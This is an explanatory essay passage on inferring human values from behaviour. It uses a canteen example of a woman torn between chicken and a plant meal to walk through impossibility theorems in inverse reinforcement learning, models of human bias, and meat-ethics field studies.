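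A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that this part added little to the earlier theorem. It is also a worst-case result, which doesn't show that the bad case is likely. A value learner that was 95 percent sure Ana was weak-willed could reasonably serve her the plant meal. But that confidence can't come from her policy if the rival readings all fit it.

### Preferring the simpler reading

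Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Applied to Ana's lunches alone, the rule would favor indifference, which requires only a liking for chicken worth 2.2 points. Weak will requires a liking, a concern, and the fraction of that concern she feels at noon. But once the record includes her remark to her friend and her distress at the footage, indifference also requires further assumptions, for example that she wishes to please and is squeamish.

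Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reading by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They construct three absurd readings that are nearly as simple as the simplest possible one. Their proofs use policies without randomness, so we assume that Ana takes the plant meal on every tenth working day and the chicken on the other nine.

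In one of these readings, Ana values nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner is a fixed list of what she eats and says, which would be the same whatever her values were. In the earlier reading of indifference, by contrast, she doesn't care about animals but enjoys her lunch. A system that inferred she valued nothing would have no reason to choose one dish over the other for her, or to serve her lunch at all.

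In another, Ana values exactly what she does. She gets 1 point for each thing she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wanted plants on the tenth day, so that meal was neither a lapse nor an act of conscience. She also values, for its own sake, the act of telling her friend that animal suffering matters. She never makes a mistake, so nobody could help her choose better.

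A similar reading is possible under noisy rationality. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities is a reward function that reproduces her choices. If Ana takes chicken nine times in ten, this gives chicken $\ln 0.9$, or about −0.1 points, and the plant meal $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3. The difference is again 2.2. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and warn that it generally differs from the true reward, even though it fits the choices perfectly.

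The third absurd reading is that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does. She loses a point for each thing she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. A system trying to help her would serve plants on nine days and chicken on the tenth, and would discourage her from telling anyone that animals matter.

The argument that these readings are simple has two steps. First, for any reading that fits Ana, applying its planner to its reward function produces her policy. That instruction is very short, so her policy can't be much more complex than the simplest reading that fits. Second, a few short instructions turn her policy into any of the absurd readings, such as "give 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise". If the simplest reading that fits takes a million bits to write down, and the conversions add at most 500 bits in total, then none of the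 absurd readings takes more than 1,000,500 bits.

They also prove that every sensible reading has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well. The opposite reading reverses the sign of everything the person values, and its planner reverses the signs back before choosing as it did before. This makes the reading longer by little more than two minus signs. In the opposite reading of the weak-willed Ana, she dislikes the taste of chicken by 3.2 points, values the suffering behind it at 5 points, and has a planner that reverses both values. She eats the same lunches, but the chicken is now better for her by 1.8 points instead of worse by 1.8.

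One could penalize readings that take a long time to compute as well as those that take a long time to write down, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd readings do well on that measure too. Limiting only the complexity of the values doesn't help, because the Ana who values nothing has the simplest values possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity favors the other two absurd readings, whose planners are trivial. Requiring the planner and values to be about equally complex rules out all three, but mixtures of them can take their place. For instance, Ana might value nothing from Monday to Wednesday, and on Thursday and Friday value exactly what she does.

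### What the proofs leave open

The proofs about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure it. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the true reading of Ana, that reading is the simplest. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can express the conversions briefly. They rely on intuition to judge how brief is brief enough, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

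Small differences in length may also matter more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. A common form of Occam's razor halves a reading's probability for every extra bit. If the sign-flipped reading of Ana took ten more bits than the original, it would be about a thousand times less probable, and many people would consider that enough to decide between them. But the proof doesn't establish which reading is shorter, and in some languages it could be the flipped one.

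Armstrong and Mindermann's larger claim, that simplicity leads away from the truth about people, also requires the sensible readings to be clearly more complex than the absurd ones. They state this as a conjecture, and their informal argument for it is that a sensible reading has to describe a person's biases in numerical detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible reading has to give the size of this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Ana's weak will would also have to give the value of $d$ after a large breakfast, or next to a vegetarian colleague.

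People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible reading of a person's behavior contains information about whoever is judging it, as well as the information in the behavior itself.

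None of this proves the conjecture. Ana's behavior is very complex, since a human brain produces it, and the shortest description of it might include her values and biases. In that case the absurd readings would still be nearly as short, but strictly choosing the shortest would lead to the sensible one. An objector can add that the same argument would undermine the use of simplicity in physics. Someone could explain all of history with an initially empty universe and the single law "everything that happened, happens", yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories.

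The comparison with physics is helpful but incomplete. A physicist wants to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run. The equivalent for Ana is predicting her behavior in every situation, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner can already do. Dividing that behavior into values and mistakes is a further task. A sensible reading therefore has to specify her mistakes as well as her behavior, which makes it longer unless some short rule derives the mistakes from the behavior. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence that none exists. The same NeurIPS reviewer first called the complexity assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but raised the score after finding Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing. The conjecture is plausible but unproved.

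### How people manage it

People work out what others want all the time and often agree about it, which looks impossible if behavior is compatible with any values. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. For example, someone who sees a man slip on ice and concludes that he didn't want to fall is using a normative assumption.

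This reply makes the result less bleak, because it means people already have the missing assumptions. But people agree most in easy cases like the man on the ice. Ana's friends might well disagree about whether she is weak-willed or has made up her mind, and then shared assumptions would do little to settle her case.

Another objection is that behavior isn't the only evidence. Two people could behave identically in every situation but have different mental processes, and a brain scan might reveal the difference. Ana could even have a concern for animals that never affects what she does or says, and only her brain would show it. The theorem covers policies, so it doesn't prove that such evidence is useless. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases off it.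 Armstrong answered only that a post on the issue was coming. Byrnes identified the difficulty, since a scan doesn't by itself show which activity is a value and which is a craving.

### Unlimited data without a model of error

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without theorems. He imagines a value learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes all practical obstacles, and he considers it wide open.

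For Ana, the table would list what she orders at every hour and price, and after every film. A system could copy her choices from that table alone. To improve on them, it also needs a model of her errors that shows which parts of her behavior to preserve and which to correct.

The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but Christiano points out that this gives no guidance here. The weak-will account of Ana and the skeptic's account both predict her behavior perfectly. He also doesn't expect a principled answer from asking what the human brain optimizes, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't the kind of value anyone was trying to infer from Ana's lunch.

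He does think that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally. There are also ways to avoid modeling every error. One could ask what Ana would choose with more information and more time to think, though this assumes that those choices deserve more trust. Or one could model only the errors that matter for the decision at hand. For Ana's meal planner, the only question is whether the plant meal is better for her than the chicken, and a modest premise can be enough to answer it.

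At nine in the morning, she mostly orders the plant meal. Assume that she never feels more than her full concern ($d \le 1$) or believes in more than the true harm ($q \le 1$), and that the chicken's taste advantage is the same at both hours. Feeling and knowing more could then only lower her morning log-odds of −1.8, so the plant meal must be better for her by at least 1.8 points. This rules out both the skeptic's account and indifference. But the morning orders rule them out only in combination with the assumptions, and the skeptic rejects the assumption that $d \le 1$.

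## Estimating the person's biases and values together

Assuming that Ana never feels more than her full concern restricts her planner only slightly, but it was enough to rule out indifference from her morning orders. A value learner can restrict the planner further by listing in advance all the kinds of mistake it will consider. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem allows every possible planner, so it doesn't apply to a learner that allows only a few. Such a learner can estimate a person's values and biases together by working out which combinations of the two make their behavior probable.

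Estimating biases and values together is still not the usual approach. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe both the economic and the machine-learning methods as inferring preferences by assuming that people maximize their rewards. The main attempts to do without that assumption date from 2015 to 2019, and more recent work has mostly refined parts of them.

### A short list of mistakes

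*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models agents who walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. They can choose a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop or either of two branches of a Donut Store. The examples are about temptation and don't involve animals.

All their agents choose by a rule called softmax, in which the probability of an action $a$ is

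$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha \, \text{EU}(a)}$$

Here $\text{EU}(a)$ is the total utility that the agent expects from the action and whatever follows it. If $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably it picks the best option. This is the same noisy rationality model as before, and the formula for Ana's lunch is the case with two options and $\alpha = 1$.

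Evans and colleagues then add two systematic kinds of mistake. An agent can have false beliefs, for instance that the Noodle Shop is open when it has closed. It can also be inconsistent over time, because it discounts the future hyperbolically. A reward $D$ steps away then counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1 + kD}$$

of its full utility, where $k$ measures impatience (and has nothing to do with the earlier penalty for self-deception). With $k = 1$ and the delay in days, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

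Such a person's behavior also depends on whether she foresees the change. A *naive* agent expects its future self to keep to today's plan. It takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a Donut Store on the way, and goes in. A *sophisticated* agent with similar preferences predicts that it would go in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the donuts. If no such route exists, it either goes straight to the nearest donuts or, if it wants the cafe enough, correctly predicts that it will resist them.

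If Ana is weak-willed, whether she foresees her weakness would show mainly in what she does before lunch. A naive Ana goes into the canteen intending to take the plant meal and comes out with chicken, while a sophisticated Ana, who expects this to happen, might bring lunch from home. Nine chicken lunches in ten suggest that she is naive, or that she knows her weakness but has no convenient way to avoid the counter.

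The learner calculates how probable the observed walk is under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), then applies Bayes' rule. Evans and colleagues use a prior in which the quantities are independent and all values within fixed limits are equally likely.

Such a prior could decide Ana's case, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose the learner knows that $t = 3.2$ and $q = 1$, so that her noon lunches require $d \cdot w = 1$. Before seeing the lunches, it considers every $d$ from 0 to 1 and every $w$ from 0 to 10 equally likely. Afterward, its probability density for $w$ is proportional to $1/w$ between 1 and 10. The plant meal is better for Ana if $w$ is above 3.2, and the probability of this is 49 percent. The same lunches would give a probability of 61 percent if someone had set the upper limit on $w$ at 20 instead of 10,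 and 28 percent if they had set it at 5.

### What people inferred from the same walks

From the naive walk, the model infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, or it wouldn't have set off in that direction. But it can't prefer the cafe strongly enough to resist the donuts at the door.

Evans and colleagues compared inferences like this with human judgments, assuming that people are good at reading one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups rated explanations of either the naive walk or the sophisticated detour. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of the naive walk, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety and to simply preferring donuts or a long walk. However, the participants knew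 that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested it liked the cafe best.

In the second experiment, both hints were removed and participants wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the naive walk and forty explained the detour. This time they mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Someone might say, for example, that the agent didn't know about the nearer Donut Store, or that it had been heading for the Noodle Shop and found it closed. In each case, the three leading explanations were the same for the model and the participants. Temptation does worse in the model because it produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

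A learner who saw only Ana's lunches would favor the explanation that she simply likes chicken, the same one favored under Occam's razor. Her remark to her friend is evidence of weak will, as the two earlier episodes were in the first experiment, but only if the learner takes it as sincere.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts in two of three episodes and take the long detour to the cafe in the other. The model that allowed for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the participants judged that it did. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the visit to the cafe only as noise.

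The 54 percent is weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 7 points either way, which includes an even split, and the usual interval for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about twice as wide. Still, many people don't just count meals, since about half of the participants inferred a preference for the restaurant that the agent chose less often.

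### Why the undiscounted utility counts as the real preference

The claim that this agent prefers the cafe rests on an assumption that its three meals can't justify. The model separates utilities from discounting, and the learner outputs the undiscounted utilities as the agent's preferences. At the door of the Donut Store, however, the discounted values favor the donuts. Someone could call those the agent's real preferences and say that it overrated the cafe while the donuts were still far away. Both interpretations predict the same behavior. The skeptic who thinks Ana judges her concerns correctly at lunch disagrees with us in the same way.

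The premise is reasonable in many cases. Evans and colleagues mention a daily smoker who wishes to quit, and few people would say that his smoking shows what he values. The agent that takes a detour also accepts a longer route to avoid the donuts. But it chooses the detour before it comes near the donuts, and someone still has to decide that its earlier judgment deserves more weight than its later one.

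Even the random part of behavior has more than one interpretation. In the economists' models, as Rawat and Rust explain, a person always picks the option that is best for her, and her choices look random only because she knows things that the observer doesn't. On this view, Ana may take the plant meal on the one day in ten when the chicken looks dry, and none of her lunches is a mistake. Her choice probabilities still follow the same softmax formula.

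Hyperbolic discounting also fits the donut example better than Ana's case. A donut gives pleasure now and has bad effects later, but the chicken's suffering is over by the time Ana picks up her tray. To apply the formula, we have to suppose that the later effect is her own remorse. If she feels it at eight in the evening, and we count the eight hours from noon as one step of delay, then with $k = 4$ the remorse has a fifth of its full weight at noon. This reproduces the weak-will reading, with $t = 3.2$, $w = 5$ and $d = 0.2$.

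The two models make different predictions for orders placed at nine in the morning. The taste of lunch is then three hours away and counts for 0.4 of its full value, while the remorse is eleven hours away and counts for about 0.15. The log-odds of chicken are $0.4 \times 3.2 - 0.15 \times 5$, or about 0.5, so Ana should order chicken about 62 percent of the time. In the earlier example, she ordered it only 14 percent of the time.

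A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting can still fit both rates, but with $k = 4$ it needs $t = 9.5$ and $w = 36$. Like the earlier model, it infers that the plant meal is better for Ana. It would do so for any $k$, because someone who discounts this way and mostly orders the plant meal in advance must dislike the later remorse more than she likes the taste. But the learner estimates the plant meal's advantage at about 27 points instead of 1.8. This difference matters little if the system only has to choose between two lunches at the same price. If it also has to weigh Ana's concern for animals against money or health, the choice of bias could change its advice completely.

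### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An obvious response is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show why this is appealing with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might even delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

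Shah and colleagues represent the planner as a neural network that takes a description of the environment and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network to fit the behavior, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. If training could adjust both without limit, the impossibility theorem would apply, so they add assumptions.

They assume throughout that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone doesn't rule out the sign-flipped reading of a person, so they add one of two assumptions. The first is that what the person wants is already known for some tasks, so the learner can infer her biases from those. The second is that her planning is close to perfect. Under the second assumption, they first train the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adapt it to the person.

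Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They used twelve kinds of agent: perfect, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, plus a noisy version of each. The scores below are the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

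| Learner | Perfect agent | Noisy naive agent | Average over all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes a perfect planner | 87.3% | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 73.9% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 98.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learns both together from a near-perfect start | 88.5% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, learns both together without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
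| Exact calculation, no learned planner | 98.1% | 47.7% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues still conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs this benefit. They cite the results for the perfect agent, where exact calculation scored 98 percent and the learned planners scored about ten points less. But exact calculation did well there because its assumption about the agent was nearly right. Averaged over all twelve agents, it scored well below both learned planners that had an extra assumption.

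The noisy naive agent most resembles a weak-willed Ana. For this agent, learning the planner from tasks with known rewards worked almost perfectly. Learning the planner and the rewards together from a near-perfect start did no better than assuming noisy rationality.

The learner without the near-perfect start predicted behavior best, even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learner predicted an agent's moves after the walls had changed. For the naive agent without noise, the learner without the near-perfect start predicted 71 percent of the moves, compared with 62 percent for the learner with it. Choosing between the two by their predictions would therefore have meant picking the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agent valued.

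Both extra assumptions are awkward for Ana. The learner might know what she wants in some other task, such as catching a train or filing her taxes on time, and measure her lapses there. It would then have to assume that she lapses in the same way when she chooses lunch, but someone who files her taxes early may still give in to the smell of chicken. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of uniform planning strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

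The assumption of near-perfect planning leads a learner to favor the weighed trade-off over weak will before it has observed any of Ana's lunches. Under the weighed trade-off, she prefers the chicken and plans perfectly apart from random error, whereas under weak will she picks the worse lunch nine times out of ten. The assumption prevents absurd readings, such as the one in which she wants the opposite of everything she does, but it also counts against weak will, which is not absurd.

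### When the assumed bias is slightly wrong

No list of biases will describe a person exactly, so it matters how much a small error in the list can affect the inferred values. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless for a learner that assumes noisy rationality. The learner can be wrong about the amount of noise, because this only changes the scale of the inferred values. More generally, it will identify the best course of action for anyone who, in every situation, picks the best option more often than any other. This isn't guaranteed for other people.

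Drivers probably come close to meeting this condition. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL. In Ana's case, the learner is trying to find out whether she meets the condition, which she does if she is indifferent but not if she is weak-willed.

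Errors about discounting are more dangerous. Most IRL work assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in $\gamma$, however small, can make the inferred values badly wrong.

The undetectable bonus at the canteen door shows how this happens. If the learner assumes $\gamma = 0.9$, it cannot detect a bonus of 900 points for going in combined with a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later, because $900 - 0.9 \times 1000 = 0$. But if Ana's real $\gamma$ is 0.91, she would lose 10 points on every visit if she had these values, and might stay away. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, she would lose 10,000. An error of only 0.01 in $\gamma$ can therefore allow an unlimited error in the inferred values. A small error in the learner's model of what her actions lead to can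 be just as harmful.

These are worst-case results, and a sensible prior would make it very improbable that Ana gets 900 points from a door. Skalse and Abate have only preliminary results on how much restrictions of this kind help. They also describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So a rough model of Ana's weak will may well be better than none, though this isn't guaranteed.

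Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the analysis to hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behavior better than exponential discounting. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can make a plan and later prefer to abandon it. In their example, an agent loses 1 point by buying a gym membership, loses 16 by exercising at the next step, and gains 30 at the step after that. With $k = 1$, a reward $t$ steps away is divided by $1 + t$, so the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ at the start. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so the agent would rather go home.

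A naive agent buys the membership and goes home without exercising, while a sophisticated agent doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* agent, which sticks to the preferences it had at the start and exercises. All three have the same values and impatience, so a learner that gets the type wrong can easily misjudge both.

They then prove that even when the type and the discounting are known exactly, in almost any environment where actions make a difference, the same behavior fits reward functions that recommend different policies under another way of discounting. Unlimited data from that environment doesn't help. Suppose the learner knows that Ana gives this evening half the weight of the present, and at noon she acts as if chicken were better by 2.2 points. She might enjoy it 2.2 points more and feel nothing later, or she might enjoy it 5 points more and lose 5.6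 points to regret in the evening, since $5 - 0.5 \times 5.6$ is also 2.2. If the evening should count in full, the chicken is better by 2.2 points in the first case and worse by 0.6 in the second.

The morning orders overcome this problem only if, as the example assumed, a given lunch is worth the same to Ana whenever she orders it. The theorem allows a reward for any step, including the ordering. If she enjoys ordering something virtuous at nine in the morning, her early orders don't show that the remorse outweighs the taste.

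### Recent work on varying rationality

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 let a person's rationality vary. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, it improves over time, and a learner observing the person can do almost as well as she does by treating her latest choice as the best one. For Ana, this would usually mean serving chicken. The method suits someone who learns from her mistakes, but a weak-willed person may repeat the same mistake for years, which would violate the assumption that she improves.

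*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. Earlier methods adjusted the assumed rationality for each person or each type of feedback. The paper objects that giving less weight to every response in a situation that invites bias also discounts the responses of people who avoided the bias. Similarly, a learner that gave less weight to all of Ana's noon choices because the chicken smells good would learn less from the one day in ten when she resisted.

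*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies a bias that resembles Ana's $d$. Its simulated drivers consider only some of the objects on the road when they plan. A driver tends to notice whatever would improve the plan, but also has habits of noticing or ignoring certain things, such as ice. Using 125 drives from each of 1,000 drivers, the method estimated their habits with ice and traffic cones well. It did less well with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers tend to notice them whatever their habits.

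They also ran ordinary IRL on the behavior of a driver who ignores ice. They supplied the driver's true rewards, so it had to infer only the noise, the discounting, and whether driving on ice carried an extra reward. The policy it inferred was much more erratic than the driver's and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Treating inattention as a taste for ice therefore gave wrong predictions as well as wrong values, so in such cases behavior does provide evidence against a bad interpretation.

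The model suggests that Ana's weak will could take another form. She may feel all of her concern on days when she thinks of the birds and none on other days. If she thinks of them one day in ten, she takes the plant meal on that day and the chicken on the other nine. This would produce the same share of plant meals as a steady $d$ of 0.2 with random error, but they would fall on the days when she thinks of the birds instead of at random.

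Banerjee and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the rewards, and they leave estimating rewards and attention together to future work. They have tested the method only on simulated behavior. The joint problem is harder because different combinations of values and habits can lead Ana to the same lunches. In their model, keeping an object in mind subtracts 1 point. With $t = 3.2$ and $w = 5$, thinking of the birds saves Ana from a lunch worth $-1.8$, a net gain of 0.8 points. She thinks of them only one day in ten if her habit of ignoring them has a strength of 3 points, which brings the log-odds to $0.8 - 3 = -2.2$. If $w$ is 7, the net gain is 2.8 points, and a habit of 5 points gives the same log-odds.

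## Running tests that separate indifference, weak will and ignorance

As long as the canteen serves Ana the same two dishes in the same way, we can't tell from her lunches which reading is right. But the readings predict different choices if she learns more about the birds, orders at a different time, or can have chicken that involved no suffering. An experimenter can change each condition and watch what she does.

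### What each reading predicts

In the formula for Ana's lunch, the log-odds of chicken are $t - d \cdot w \cdot q$. Full information, if she believes it, sets $q$ to 1. Ordering well before she is hungry sets $d$ to 1, assuming that hunger and the smell of the chicken are what weaken her concern. Chicken that tastes the same but involved no suffering sets $q$ to 0. The share of lunches at which she then takes chicken depends on the reading:

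| Reading | Ordinary lunch | Full, believed information | Ordering well ahead | Harmless chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Weighed trade-off | 90% | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Weak will | 90% | 90% | 14% | 96% |
| Ignorance | 90% | 14% | 90% | 96% |

Informing the ignorant Ana lowers her log-odds to $3.2 - 5 = -1.8$, and ordering ahead does the same for the weak-willed Ana. At an ordinary lunch, concern lowers the log-odds by one point. Making the chicken harmless removes that effect, so the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 3.2. The indifferent Ana has no concern to remove, so her choices stay the same.

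The first two tests are powerful. If Ana is ignorant, observing about two of her lunches after she learns the facts will typically give odds of twenty to one for ignorance over the other readings. The harmless chicken is a much weaker test, because 96 percent is hard to distinguish from 90. It would take about 115 lunches, or more than five months of working days, to reach the same odds against indifference.

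The canteen could speed this up by charging more for both kinds of chicken. If the surcharge lowers chicken's value to Ana by 2.2 points, she should take ordinary chicken half the time under every reading. She would take harmless chicken half the time if she is indifferent and 73 percent of the time otherwise, and about 27 lunches would be enough. But a surcharge might have side effects, because in Hestermann and colleagues' model a higher price also makes people more honest with themselves about the animals.

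Together, the tests can also measure mixed cases. Suppose Ana takes harmless chicken 96 percent of the time, ordinary chicken 14 percent of the time after learning the facts, and ordinary chicken 77 percent of the time when she orders ahead without the facts. Her rate for harmless chicken gives $t = 3.2$, so $d \cdot w \cdot q = 1$ at an ordinary lunch. Her rate after learning the facts gives $d \cdot w = 5$, and her rate when ordering ahead gives $w \cdot q = 2$. So $q = 0.2$, $d = 0.5$ and $w = 10$, which means she cares a great deal about the harm but feels only half of that concern at the counter and believes in only a fifth of the harm.

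The calculation requires each test to change only one quantity. A film shown just before lunch would probably fail, since it could both teach Ana something and make her concern more vivid. The weak-willed Ana might then choose the plant meal because the film was fresh in her mind, even if she had learned nothing new. Facts given on paper the evening before would be a cleaner test of ignorance.

Denial gives the same results as the weighed trade-off, although chicken is the better lunch for Ana only under the trade-off. If she doesn't believe the facts, her $q$ stays at 0.2 and she goes on taking chicken 90 percent of the time, including when she orders ahead. She takes harmless chicken 96 percent of the time. Telling the two apart requires further tests of whether she avoids the facts and whether her beliefs change with her appetite.

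### What people do with information

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, came close to running the first test on people. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering involved in producing it, discussed the article for fifty minutes, and could watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other group did similar work on charitable giving.

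Two of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students to buy much less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable change, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn meat eating more often than other professors but report eating about as much of it.

The campus restaurants supplied receipts for 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterward, the share fell to 45 percent for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent for the others. The effect did not appear to fade over several weeks, though there were too few purchases to be sure.

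In Ana's formula, this drop is about 0.25 in the log-odds, compared with 4 for an ignorant Ana who learns the whole truth. But a small average drop could also come from large changes in a few people. If one student in twelve went from 90 percent meat to 14 percent and nobody else changed, the average would also fall by about six points.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked for students who had changed that much. They found only one who had clearly bought meat before the class and only vegetarian food afterward, and they infer that many students cut back a little. Someone who still ate meat at one lunch in seven would be harder to spot among students who mostly bought snacks and drinks, so they could have missed a few students like the ignorant Ana.

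They also sent the students $10 vouchers for a restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes. In both groups, about 90 percent of the students who used their vouchers bought meat. Students used only a third of the vouchers, and the margin of error was about six percentage points, so this result doesn't contradict the receipts. But the result would be surprising if most of these students had been eating meat only because they lacked the facts.

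The first study was weakened by only partly random assignment to the groups and by having only vegetarian teaching assistants teach the meat sessions. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) addressed the second problem by using mostly non-vegetarian assistants. All 730 students read the article on meat, and about half saw the film in class. Among the 113 students with receipts, meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases. The drop was similar under vegetarian and non-vegetarian assistants. Meat's share stayed at about 52 percent among 226 students outside the courses, whom the researchers picked by student number rather than by random assignment.

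Afterward, students who saw the film were about as likely as those who didn't to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical. Yet meat fell from 51 to 37 percent of larger purchases in the film group, and only from 50 to 47 percent in the other. If the film had worked mainly by teaching students about farms, one would expect it to change their opinions too. Perhaps it made a concern they already had easier to feel when they bought food, which would be a change in $d$. But each figure comes from fewer than sixty students, and the margins of error overlap.

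Opinions were a poor guide to purchases in general, and many students, like Ana, made purchases that conflicted with their stated views. Among those who agreed after the class that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, 35 percent of larger purchases still contained meat, compared with 50 percent among those who didn't. Some of the meatless purchases were coffees and snacks, so meat's share of these students' meals was probably higher.

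Such effects look typical, or even large, next to the rest of the evidence. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomized studies of 112 attempts to reduce people's consumption, with about 87,000 participants. Each study measured what people consumed at least a day after the attempt. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.12. Multiplying the average by 1.8, a standard rough conversion, gives a change in log-odds that would take Ana from choosing chicken 90 percent of the time to 89 percent.

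Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat had a larger effect, of 0.25 standard deviations. Green and colleagues couldn't tell whether the participants also ate less of other animal products. Someone who switched from beef to chicken would count as a success in such a study, but Ana is already eating chicken.

Besides information, their average also covers messages about what other people eat and changes to how canteens present food. The analysis has critics too. *Can we do useful meta-analysis?*, a response to two outside evaluations, calls the analysis ambitious and useful but accepts that it has important limitations.

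Even so, the average is hard to reconcile with the idea that most meat eaters are like the ignorant Ana and will change as soon as someone tells them the truth. Either such people are uncommon, or the attempts rarely convince anyone of the full truth. We can't tell which from a study that measures only meals.

An experimenter could check what people believe after they receive the information. Asking Ana how badly the birds live would help, but her answer could be polite or defensive. The experimenter could instead let her bet small sums on checkable facts, such as how much space each bird has. If she bets correctly and keeps eating chicken, plain ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

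### Who avoids the facts

In the simplified model of denial, an honest Ana would give up to 0.36 points to see the film about the farm. If she habitually denies bad news and loses 1.5 points each time, she would give up to 0.3 points to avoid the film. If she already knows the facts or doesn't care about animals, she has no reason to give up points to see it or to avoid it.

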